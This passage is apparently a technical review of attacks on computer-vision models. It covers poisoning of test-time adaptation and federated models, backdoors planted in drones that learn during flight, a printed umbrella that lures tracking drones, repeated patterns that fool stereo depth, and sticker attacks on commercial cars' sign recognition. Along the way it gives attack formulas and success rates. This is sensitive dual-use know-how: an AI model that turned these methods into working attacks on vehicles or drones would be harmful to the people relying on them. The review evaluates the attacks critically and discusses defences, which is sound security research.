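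One of the four methods they attacked, DUA, keeps a running average like the one in the example above. It was vulnerable to random noise, which an attacker can produce without knowledge of any model. Ten noisy images raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-100 pictures from 23.80% to 58.17%. (The paper's introduction attributes this result to a different method, but the detailed results show it was DUA.) The researchers froze the model before the test, so the clean images could not undo the damage.

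DUA gives its first image a weight of about 10% and later ones progressively less, down to 0.5%. A device that started adapting with a dirty lens would therefore be more exposed than one whose lens became dirty later.

TTT, another of the four methods, adapts by training on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. A hundred poisoned images raised its error rate on heavily blurred images by 36.9 percentage points, to 73.03%. Tent was more resistant. When a fifth of the incoming data was poisoned, its error rate rose by 2.9 points on clean images and 6.6 points on blurred ones.

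The models recovered if enough ordinary images followed the poisoned ones. DUA's error rate on blurred pictures was 33.83% after 500 poisoned images and then 500 ordinary blurred ones, but 55.57% when the poisoned images came last. Cong and colleagues accept that recovery is inevitable with their attack, but point out that a temporary failure could be enough to cause an accident.

An attacker may be able to harm an adapting model without designing any images. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, resubmitted pictures that the model had already misclassified. Many adaptation methods train on randomly altered copies of each image, so the error spreads to similar pictures. Over 500 rounds of 64 images, all with ordinary synthetic noise, one method's average error rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 28.85% to 47.29%. A model that did not adapt averaged 39.37%. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack removed only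 part of the benefit of adapting, and all seven methods tested still made fewer errors than the model without adaptation.

A plausible physical version of this attack is a fixed security camera pointed at an object it misclassifies. The camera would supply the same error repeatedly without anyone resubmitting images. At 30 frames a second, it would record as many images as the whole experiment used in about 18 minutes. But those frames would be almost identical, whereas the attacker in the study collected different misclassified pictures of one class.

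### Attacks on chosen images and shared models

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that affects only images with a trigger, because widespread errors could alert the owner. The attack resembles a backdoor, but the attacker plants it while the model is in use and needs no access to the original training. The attacker has a copy of the original model and, in the main experiments, supplies half of every 200-image batch.

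On CIFAR-10-C, models gave the attacker's label to 89.6 to 95.9% of images with a faint wave pattern and 79.3 to 93.3% of images with patches in the corners, depending on the adaptation method. Without the attack, both rates were about 3%. The attack's success rate averaged about 60% when the attacker's share of each batch varied between 10 and 50%, and about 38% when that share was usually near 10%.

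Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that the trigger could be a patch on a real object, but they added all their triggers digitally. Even a physical trigger would cover only part of the attack, because the attacker must also get other images with calculated pixel changes into the same batch.

In a federated system, poison can reach devices that never receive a malicious image. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten devices that each adapted to their own images and then shared their updates. Five were malicious, and half the images in their batches were poisoned. The table shows error rates on the five honest devices, with standard federated averaging and without sharing. CoTTA is an adaptation method that updates more of the model than Tent does.

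| Collection and method | Sharing, no attack | Sharing, attack | No sharing, no attack | No sharing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 18.81% | 22.05% | 18.92% | 19.03% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 18.39% | 25.18% | 18.22% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 31.87% | 44.85% | 31.41% | 32.82% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 34.06% | 49.33% | 33.76% | 38.27% |

For Tent, nearly all of the increase depended on sharing. For CoTTA, the honest devices' error rate rose by 3 to 5 points even without sharing, when the poison could not have reached them. Some of CoTTA's increase must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the attack figures are averages over five devices instead of ten.

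Smaller batches made the attack more harmful. On CIFAR-10-C with Tent, the overall error rate under attack was 21.83% with batches of 200 and 28.95% with batches of 10. Edge devices with little memory might have to use small batches. But the scenario requires half of the devices to be malicious, and a person who smears one drone's lens corrupts only one device.

### A defence that compares altered copies

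*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes a defence called SAFER. It makes four altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it, adding noise or changing its colours. It then discards whichever of the five versions has features that agree least with the others, combines the remaining predictions and adapts the model to the result. Smoothing tends to remove an attacker's fine pixel changes, so when an image has been attacked, the version SAFER left unaltered usually stands out.

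They tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with attacks designed on a substitute model. These are the average error rates.

| Model | No images attacked | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 19.9% | 62.4% |
| Tent | 14.65% | 72.17% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 15.41% | 24.18% |
| Tent with SAFER | 15.45% | 20.17% |

When every test image is malicious, the result combines evasion with poisoning. Evasion alone raised the error rate of the model without adaptation to 62.4%, so adaptation to the malicious images probably accounts for only about ten points of Tent's 72.17% error rate. Ordinary JPEG compression provided most of SAFER's protection with much less computation. An attacker who accounted for SAFER's random alterations could defeat it.

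Other defences make the normalisation harder to shift. Wu and colleagues normalised with a mix of 60% training values and 40% values from the current batch. On a model also trained on adversarial examples, this reduced the success rate of an attack using 20 malicious images to about 20% on ImageNet-C. Replacing the batch average with the median was much less effective against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10-C.

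### Could a smeared lens have the same effect?

While the smear is on the lens, adaptation will probably help. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three adaptation methods on every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Adaptation improved accuracy on blurred images by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. It reduced accuracy in only six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones such as light fog or slight defocus, in which the original model was already at least 90% accurate. These methods are meant to handle changes such as blur, so a smear could well be a weaker evasion attack against an adapting model than against a fixed one.

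The poisoning risk arises when someone wipes the lens while the model is still adjusted to blur. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran 256 batches through six severe corruptions without resetting the model and found no collapse. But the sequence contained no clean images, and all three methods normalised with the current batch's statistics, so the test cannot show how long a running average of those statistics would take to recover.

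Cong and colleagues adapted models to one ordinary corruption, such as blur, and tested them on another, such as fog. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, while designed poison consistently did the most damage. They also found that even random noise can seriously harm DUA, but blur may not have the same effect because it mainly removes detail and so changes a network's features differently.

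Accuracy would therefore most likely stay reduced for a while after a smear is cleaned off, mainly in models that keep running averages. With entropy minimisation, the damage could last longer if the smear had caused many confident mistakes. Some methods skip uncertain images when they update γ and β. This might exclude most frames from a fully blocked lens, but those frames could still distort the normalisation.

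Someone could test this directly by letting a model adapt through a dirty lens, cleaning the lens and measuring the errors on the next few hundred frames, but none of the attack studies did so. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), researchers most often test these methods on image classification under changed conditions, often with synthetic datasets such as CIFAR-10-C. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) brings the methods closer to real cameras by including normalisation updates and Tent in its experiments on real-time adaptation.

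It is also unclear whether phones or drones on sale adapt in either of these ways. Cong and colleagues list autonomous driving among the real-world uses of test-time adaptation, but they cite the research paper that introduced DUA, which is not evidence of use in a commercial product.

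## Drones that learn in flight or follow a target

A drone can also adapt by labeling frames itself during a flight and training on them. In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues describe how an enemy could exploit this. A military drone follows tanks and keeps training on what its camera records. The enemy puts a mark on the tanks, and the drone gradually learns to follow tanks that carry the mark. When the enemy removes it, the drone loses its target and hovers in place, where it is easy to attack or capture.

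This attack would poison the model through the scene alone, without access to any files. The researchers simulated it and three others, and in all four the corrupted frames entered training. But they built the attacks to test a method for investigating crashes, and did not fly a real drone. The experiments that have used real drones tested evasion with printed patterns rather than poisoning.

### How a drone's own output becomes a label

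In the simulated target-following mission, nobody labelled frames after take-off. Once the model had detected the target, the software used the model's output as the label for each new frame and updated the model after every 32 frames.

A toy model shows how this can reinforce a mistake. Let *v* be 1 if a tank is in view and *m* be 1 if the mark is in view, and let both be 0 otherwise. The model outputs "target" when the following score is positive:

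s = a·v + b·m − 1

Before the flight, *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, so a tank scores 1 with or without the mark. The model converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is 73% here. The software treats this as a definite "target" and trains the model towards 100%. With a step size of 0.5, each update on a marked tank raises both *a* and *b* by 0.5 × (1 − *p*), because the tank and the mark are both in view. After 19 updates, *b* passes 1 and the model outputs "target" for the mark alone.

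Every label has been correct up to this point. But the poisoning stops being clean-label if the camera now sees the mark on a rock, because the software labels the rock "target". The next update then raises *b* again.

However, the toy drone would not lose an unmarked tank, because the weight *a* has risen along with *b*, and a tank without the mark now scores about 2 instead of 1. For the enemy's plan to work, training must also reduce the weight on the tank's own features. This could happen if the model labelled distant or half-hidden tanks without the mark as background and then trained on those labels.

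### Four attacks in a simulator

Huang and colleagues flew a virtual quadcopter in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using two widely used autopilot programs. For each mission they collected 600 to 1,000 frames by flying manually and trained a small image network on them. The drone then flew the mission by itself and kept learning, while the researchers placed visual triggers in its simulated surroundings.

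In the landing mission, the attack placed triggers near the correct landing pad, so the model learned the trigger as part of a valid pad. In target following and local navigation, where the drone recognises places such as a road or a house, the attack combined triggers with the correct objects. In all three missions, the labels came from the model's own output.

Obstacle avoidance worked differently because a distance sensor labelled the camera frames. The researchers put triggers on obstacles below the flight path. The obstacles appeared in the camera frames, but the sensor detected a clear path, so the model learned to associate the trigger with safety. This may be the most realistic of the four attacks, because the misleading label comes from a difference between what the two sensors detect and doesn't require the model to make a mistake first.

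The table shows results for one of the four firmware versions tested. Accuracy refers to images without a trigger.

| Mission | Accuracy before poisoning | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate before poisoning | Attack success rate after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 98.8% | 83.9% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 98.4% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 61.1% |
| Local navigation | 99.1% | 75.0% | 0% | 56.3% |
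| Target following | 100% | 100% | 6.1% | 95.9% |

The attacks changed the models, but the last row does not fit the tank story well. If the poisoned model still classified every ordinary image correctly, it should have recognised a tank without the mark. The experiment seems to have produced a conventional backdoor, which causes errors when the mark is present, whereas the drone in the story fails when the mark is absent. The paper is also inconsistent about which category the model misclassified as the other.

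It doesn't state how many marked frames each attack needed or how large the marks were in the image. Both would matter with a real camera outdoors. Huang and colleagues cite the websites of the drone makers Skydio and Wing as evidence that drones increasingly learn in flight, but Wing's service terms don't establish that its drones do this. The palm-sized drone built by Cereda and colleagues is better evidence that training in flight is possible.

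### Investigating a crash without the drone

If a drone crashes in hostile territory, investigators may have only the model it carried at take-off, which lacks anything it learned in flight. The radio link is usually too slow to send back the whole updated model or the video. Huang and colleagues designed their method for this situation.

Before the flight, the software analyses the firmware and the model and maps which parts of the system can influence which others. During the flight, the drone sends back selected sensor readings and commands, along with updates for the groups of neurons that contribute most to the model's outputs. At the lowest data rate, it sent updates for about 70 of 960 groups in most missions. After a crash, the software traces the commands backwards from the abnormal motor behaviour. If they lead back to the model, investigators add the latest updates to their own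 copy of it and use an existing tool to scan that copy for backdoors.

The method correctly attributed 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%) to the poisoned model. The 48 cases combine four missions, four firmware versions and three data rates, so they represent far fewer than 48 different attacks. A poisoned model caused every crash, so attributing every crash to the model would have scored 100%. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often investigators would wrongly blame a model for a crash caused by wind or a flat battery.

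One of the two failures occurred in a landing mission at the lowest data rate. The scan found two poisoned outputs but missed the one that had caused the crash. The other occurred in target following at the middle data rate, although the scan succeeded at both the lower and the higher rate. According to the researchers, the additional neuron groups behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the others.

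The camera images are lost with the drone, so investigators might correctly establish that the model was poisoned without seeing the object that did it. They would then struggle to tell whether it was an enemy's mark or something incidental, such as a unit badge that happened to be on every tank.

### An umbrella that draws a tracking drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person without learning anything new in flight. The user selects the person on a screen, and the tracker keeps that image of them as a reference. In each later frame, it draws a box around whatever best matches the reference. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were walking away.

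Xie, Fakih and colleagues, in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a printed umbrella that the tracked person opens and points at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. An object's size in the image is proportional to its real size divided by its distance, so the drone stops when

r · s_u / D = s_h / D₀

Here s_h is the person's height, s_u is the umbrella's height as the camera sees it, *r* is the share of the umbrella's height inside the box, D₀ is the original distance and *D* is the new distance. For a person of 1.8 metres, an umbrella of 1.2 metres and a box covering half the umbrella's height, a drone that started 12 metres away would stop at 4 metres.

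The researchers first tested four open-source trackers whose internals they knew. They built a drone for the tests, but for safety an operator carried it towards the umbrella until the box had returned to its original size. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. In nearly every test the drone ended up within 6 metres of the umbrella, though tests that started at 6 metres met that mark from the outset. The harder goal was to bring the drone within half a metre, close enough to hit it. Ordinary versions of the pattern never achieved this, but versions designed to keep working as the drone approached achieved it every time on the two trackers they were made for.

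They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what software the drones ran. A net gun can reach a target nine metres away, and the light attack on stereo cameras described in *DoubleStar* (2021) has a working range of six metres.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
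| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

These flights were real, so they are stronger evidence than the simulated crashes, but ten flights per drone are too few to establish exact rates. In a separate demonstration, the researchers drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it with a net gun. They suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini's checks on the tracker's state.

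The paper gives no results for these drones with a plain umbrella. In the example above, a box around an entire ordinary umbrella would bring the drone from 12 metres to 8, and 9 metres would already count as success. But a recording of the Mini's control screen showed the box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern. Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, so opening an umbrella was evidently not enough. The successful pattern resembled a standing person, which may explain why it worked on unfamiliar software.

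The patterns also worked to some extent on people and places the researchers had not used to design them. In digital tests on recorded video, the average success rate over a range of criteria was 53.6% for familiar people and places and 34.0% when both were new. An umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0% and 12.6% respectively.

None of this was poisoning, because the trackers' parameters stayed the same. It could become poisoning if a drone updated its reference picture after each apparent match, as some phones do with face templates. The drone might then store a piece of the umbrella in place of the person. A drone that trained on its own bounding boxes would also learn from misplaced ones. Xie and colleagues did not test either possibility.

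Such a drone could check each box before learning from it, but the umbrella can be designed to pass some checks. One defence tests whether a box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It flagged 60.7% of cases with the basic pattern, but only 2.8% with a pattern optimised to evade it. Another defence compares the tracker's output with a separate detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It flagged 52.4% of cases with the adapted pattern, but also 66.3% with a harmless umbrella, so it would discard many good frames on a rainy day.

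### Why repeated stripes confuse stereo cameras

A drone with two cameras side by side can measure distance more directly than a tracker that relies on the size of a box. Each point in the scene appears at a slightly different horizontal position in the two images. The difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

Z = f · B / δ

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and δ is the disparity in pixels. To find δ, the software compares a small area of the left image with different positions in the right image and chooses the best match.

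A repeated pattern offers several equally good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

C(x, δ) ≈ C(x, δ + n·w)

where *C* measures how badly the two areas match at pixel *x*, *w* is the width of one repetition and *n* is any whole number. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. A fence 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If its slats repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 match almost as well, and the software could place the fence at 15 or 7.5 metres.

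The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. They used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a test site, and were due to present the work at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. The announcement gives no distance errors or success rates. It mentions drones as another possible target but describes no drone test. Rampazzi says ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

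A small pattern can be enough, according to the University of Florida, but simple repetition doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* tested a plainly repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres away, and the model still judged the distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more elaborate structure. A model can probably use the surroundings of a small patch to choose the right match, but not when the pattern fills most of the view.

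Other teams have also tested such attacks outside the simulator. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests in which a ground vehicle with stereo cameras drove towards printed patches and recorded about 144 pairs of images per test. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a printed texture covers an object so that its estimated depth blends into the background. The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo images, and report missed obstacles and faulty path planning when they applied the attack to a complete driving system. Light can also create false matches. In the *DoubleStar* attack, bright spots in the two images can look like a single nearby obstacle.

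These are all evasion attacks, but an attack on stereo depth could also poison training if the depth readings were used as labels. In the simulated obstacle-avoidance mission, the drone learned from camera frames labelled by a distance sensor. If that sensor were a pair of cameras, a striped wall might make it report a clear path where there was none, and the drone would train on a wrong label. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

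More training data would not help such a drone if the stripes also corrupted the new labels. Rampazzi's team instead tried to fix the matching. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. Either change would protect the labels as well as the immediate decision to brake or turn.

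### Poisoned data in drone swarms

Federated learning can spread the effect of one drone's poisoned data to the rest of a swarm. *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms* (Kostage, Adepu and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a research platform for drones and wireless networks, using emulated scenarios with two to five drones, one of them malicious. The shared model learned to detect network attacks from tables of internet traffic, not from camera images. The attacker had access to the files on at least one drone and either reversed labels or added noise to the numbers.

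On one of the two datasets, the model reached 93.2% accuracy without poisoning. With noise as the attack and a poisoning level of 33%, accuracy was 85.8% with adversarial training alone. It was 91.1% when the researchers also used differential privacy, which adds noise to the training updates. The abstract, however, gives 91.1% as the result for adversarial training alone. The comparison includes no result for noisy data without a defence, so it doesn't show how much the attack alone would have lowered accuracy or how much of that loss the defences prevented.

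With reversed labels, using both defences lengthened a run on active drones from 232 to 857 seconds. Peak processor use rose from 216% to 233%, although the abstract describes 233% as the increase. A master's thesis, *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, repeats the 91.1% and 233% figures from the same platform and adds tests of attacks on the network connection.

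In some runs, the drones trained an image detector on a public collection of aerial pictures, but only to create a realistic computing load. A run with the detector took 10,124 seconds, almost three hours, while flights on the platform last 25 to 60 minutes. A swarm with similar hardware would therefore have trouble retraining a full detector within one flight. Poisoned frames might instead take effect over several missions, or in a much smaller model like the one on the palm-sized drone.

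No swarm experiment has yet tested whether a real object, such as a marked tank that several drones follow, could poison a shared model through the drones' cameras. In the closest experiment with images, Iftee and colleagues edited image files instead.

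## How digital and physical attacks differ

The eight cases differ in how much of the attack took place in front of a real sensor. The table lists one main experiment for each case, plus a second for the sound and drone cases, where researchers tested both poisoning and evasion. The table marks evasion attacks "No learning" because no corrupted frame entered training.

| Case | How the poison entered training | How the researchers tested it | Hardware | Main result |
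|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboards at traffic lights | Simulated billboards, correct labels | Simulated drive with the pictures switched | None | 33.89% accuracy, against 98.25% without poisoning |
| Patterned glasses | Glasses drawn on photographs, which the software accepted as the owner | Unedited photographs of the attacker | None | 77 to 100% success after ten injections, but about 15% against an unknown network |
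| Sunglasses as a trigger | Real photographs, false labels | Real photographs | Phone camera | 94 to 100% success |
| Mud and lane detection | Brown pixels edited into images, false labels | Edited images, then dirt on a real lens | Small robot car | Robot left its lane in 75 to 85% of runs with a dirty lens |
| Stickers on the lens | No learning | Real objects filmed through printed stickers | Camera | Intended wrong output in 52% of frames |
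| Sound and a vibration sensor | Sound played while the monitor was learning | A real faulty fan | Accelerometer, no camera | Monitor treated the fault as normal in one demonstration |
| Sound and a phone camera | No learning | Drives through a city | Phone in a car | Chosen objects hidden in 98.3% of attempts |
| Test-time adaptation | Noisy image files | Clean image files | None | Error rate rose from 23.80% to 58.17% |
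| Drones that learn in flight | Objects in a simulated scene | Simulated flights | None | 56 to 96% success |
| Drones that follow a person | No learning | Real flights towards a printed umbrella | Three commercial drones | Two came within half a metre in 60% and 80% of flights |

Sunglasses are the only trigger in the table that a real camera recorded for both training and testing, but the attacker also had to add falsely labelled photographs. The attack on the vibration sensor required no access to files or labels, but it involved no camera. Dao and colleagues came closest to planting a camera backdoor by changing only the scene. They trained networks on unedited, correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, but the attack worked for only a few pairs of people.

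### From an edited pixel to a photographed object

An attacker who edits an image file chooses the exact pixel values that reach the network. Placing a printed pattern in the scene gives less control, because the attacker chooses only what is printed and every step between the paper and the network affects those values.

Printers can't reproduce every colour, so the pattern changes before it even leaves the attacker's desk. Distance then shrinks it. The width of an object in the image is

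w = f · W / Z

where *W* is its real width, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimetre sticker is 30 pixels wide at 10 metres and 6 pixels wide at 50 metres. A detail one centimetre across shrinks from one pixel to a fifth of a pixel, and the camera averages it with its surroundings. If the sticker faces 60 degrees away from the camera, it also appears only half as wide.

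Dim light reduces the contrast between printed shades. Suppose two shades of ink reflect 40% and 44% of the light. In bright sun, where white paper has a pixel value of 255, they have values of about 102 and 112. In deep shade, where white paper might reach only 25, they have values of about 10 and 11, and ordinary sensor noise can hide the difference. A longer exposure would restore some of the contrast.

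The lens blurs neighbouring points together. Each element of the sensor measures only red, green or blue, so a tiny red dot that lands on a green filter almost disappears. Noise removal can smooth away fine speckle, whether random or deliberate, and compression mostly discards fine detail. In the tests by Koziak and Guo, JPEG compression alone prevented most of the damage from a digital attack on an adapting model.

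Digital attacks often make faint changes across the whole image, which a camera can hardly capture, according to the survey by Wei and colleagues. Physical attackers also cannot make slight changes to things out of reach, such as the sky. They therefore tend to use large, bold patterns on objects they can reach, which people notice more easily. Attackers who place a covering over the lens face a similar trade-off, because it has to mislead the model without visibly spoiling the picture.

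Edits to stored training images avoid all these steps, so they can be as faint as Dao and colleagues' clean-label poison. Someone standing in front of a camera has no practical way to make such changes.

### Designing a pattern for many views

Wei and colleagues credit Kurakin and colleagues with first showing, in 2016, that adversarial examples could work in the physical world. Kurakin's team printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still misidentified many of them.

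In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues disputed that altered road signs were a danger to self-driving cars. A moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and in their tests a network recognised altered stop signs correctly in most pictures. They thought a pattern might work only within a narrow range of distances, so the car would still read the sign correctly for most of its approach. But they left open whether somebody could design a pattern that worked in most conditions.

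Athalye and colleagues soon did so with a method called expectation over transformation. One of their examples was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. The method simulates many views of the object and looks for the pattern δ that minimises the average attack loss:

J(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(Tᵢ(x + δ)), t)

Here *x* is the object, Tᵢ is one of *n* simulated views, *f* is the network and *t* is the output the attacker wants. Each view might change the object's size, angle or brightness. A common choice for the loss *L* is −ln p, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to *t*, so a low loss means the attack is working.

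Suppose an attacker compares two patterns in three views.

| View | Pattern A, probability | Pattern A, loss | Pattern B, probability | Pattern B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 99% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Far | 5% | 3.00 | 60% | 0.51 |
| From the side | 10% | 2.30 | 55% | 0.60 |
| Average | | 1.77 | | 0.49 |

An attacker who tested only the near view would choose A, which fails in the other two. B does better on average and gives the output the attacker wants in all three views.

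The program improves a pattern in the same way. If brightening one spot would lower the loss by 0.6 in the near view but raise it by 0.4 from far away and by 0.5 from the side, the average loss would rise by 0.1, so the program darkens the spot. Fine details tend to help in one view and hurt in another, so their effects mostly cancel out, leaving coarser shapes that work in many views.

The method can only prepare for conditions that the simulated views include. RP2, an attack on road signs from the same period, instead used real photographs taken in varying conditions, which Wei and colleagues consider more realistic. They also note that it's often unclear how much each simulated change contributes, although one team has tested 13 such changes in physical experiments.

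*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. The attack did not require knowledge of how the system worked. This result countered the claim that movement alone defeats such attacks, but only for that system.

### The same patch through six cameras

Simulated views usually leave out the camera's own processing. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by photographing the same scenes with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones. The detector's confidence stayed fairly stable across the devices for people without a patch, but varied considerably for people with one.

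They then trained a network to imitate a camera's image processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. Two programs took turns. One changed the patch *P* to increase the detector's error, and the other changed the camera settings Θ to reduce it:

max over P, min over Θ: L(g(x, F(P; Θ)), y)

*F* is the simulated processing, *g* is the detector, *x* is the scene and *y* is the correct answer. A high *L* now means the attack is working. This contest optimizes the patch for the camera settings that weaken it most, rather than for the average view, as expectation over transformation does.

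Each device took 20 photographs of each patch. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the patch hid the person from the YOLOv5 detector.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New patch, no simulated camera | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
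| New patch, simulated camera but no contest | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| New patch, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Digital and physical results can differ widely. T-SEA hid 44.5% of people in edited images but almost nobody in photographs. The new patch worked better in photographs, hiding between 90 and 100% of people, compared with 54.4% in edited images. The photographs were probably an easier test, since the edited images showed about three people each.

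Much of the new patch's improvement over older patches does not come from the simulated camera. Without it, the patch already averaged 70%, compared with 17.5% for AdvPatch. Adding the simulated camera without searching for its worst settings left the average about the same (68%), while the full method, which includes that search, reached 96%. The additional gain seems to come from the search rather than from simulating a camera.

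The researchers designed and tested the patch on YOLOv5, so the results show that it transfers between cameras, but not whether it transfers between models. They tested only evasion. A company that collects frames from a mixed fleet of cameras would also record a planted object through many kinds of processing, but a large, simple object should tolerate this better than a patch. Wenger and colleagues' bandana, for example, tolerated being filmed with a different phone.

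### Poisoning aimed at one object from many sides

The attack by Chen and colleagues edits training images so that a model misclassifies one particular car, and it also has to work as the view of the car changes. The car needs no sticker or other trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to return when the model is in use.

The attacker has a few photographs of the car and averages over them, much as expectation over transformation averages over views. Let g_t be the average gradient that the photographs would produce if they carried the wrong label, and g_p the gradient from the edited training images. Witches' Brew, the earlier method, compared only their directions. Chen and colleagues multiplied this mismatch by the squared distance between the two gradients:

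D = ‖g_p − g_t‖² · (1 − cos(g_p, g_t))

Suppose g_t is (10, 0), and the attacker can produce either (0.8, 0.6) or (8, 6). Both point in the same direction, so both have a directional mismatch of 0.2. But their squared distances from g_t are 85 and 40, which makes *D* 17 for the first and 8 for the second. The second gradient is also ten times as long, so it moves the model's parameters ten times as far in one training step.

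Gradient length matters because the poisoned images have correct labels. The model usually classifies such images well already, so their gradients are small, and ordinary training images can easily outweigh them. The edits have to imitate the large gradient that a wrongly labelled photograph of the target produces.

Simulated views did not help here, although they work well for printed patterns. This is probably because the designer of a printed pattern knows the whole pattern and can calculate how it looks when tilted or darkened. Rotating or darkening a photograph of a car's front does not show what its side looks like. The attacker needs more real photographs, which are easy to take if the car is parked in the street. Getting write access to the training images is much harder, and nobody appears to have produced comparable gradients by arranging objects in front of a camera.

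### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Attacks on a finished product face difficulties beyond camera and viewpoint. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested black-box evasion attacks on four car models from major brands, all from 2023 or 2024, but did not say which result belongs to which car. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, designed each one on two publicly available detectors, and then put the altered signs in front of the cars.

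Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The researchers tried each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Every car recognised the ordinary signs every time. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks to unfamiliar models.

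Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. One came from an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. Success on research models was therefore a poor guide to success on these cars.

The researchers suspect the cars' memory for signs is part of the reason. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars had retained the sign.

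A hiding attack on such a car has to work every time the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works with probability *q* at each, the success rates are

hiding = qⁿ
fake sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a camera has ten chances to detect an object, an attack that hides it must work every time, so a 90% success rate per chance gives only 35% overall. At 50% per chance, hiding almost never succeeds, but a fake sign, which has to be detected only once, succeeds 99.9% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so real chances are not independent and the contrast would be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their own calculations, some attacks with earlier success rates of around 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This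 is also a weakness of expectation over transformation, because a pattern that works well on average can still fail in the one view that matters.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, since the car without it resisted all six and the car that fell for two had it. The slow speed may also have made hiding harder, because covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted every car sold under five brands and tested only one model from each of four brands.

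Automatic labelling could also make it easier to add a fake sign than to hide a real one. If a company's software remembered a sign after detecting it once and copied it into the labels for the car's whole approach, one mistaken detection of a fake sign would corrupt all those labels. Hiding a real sign would require fooling the detector throughout the approach. None of the tests examined how the cars' manufacturers label their data.

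### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

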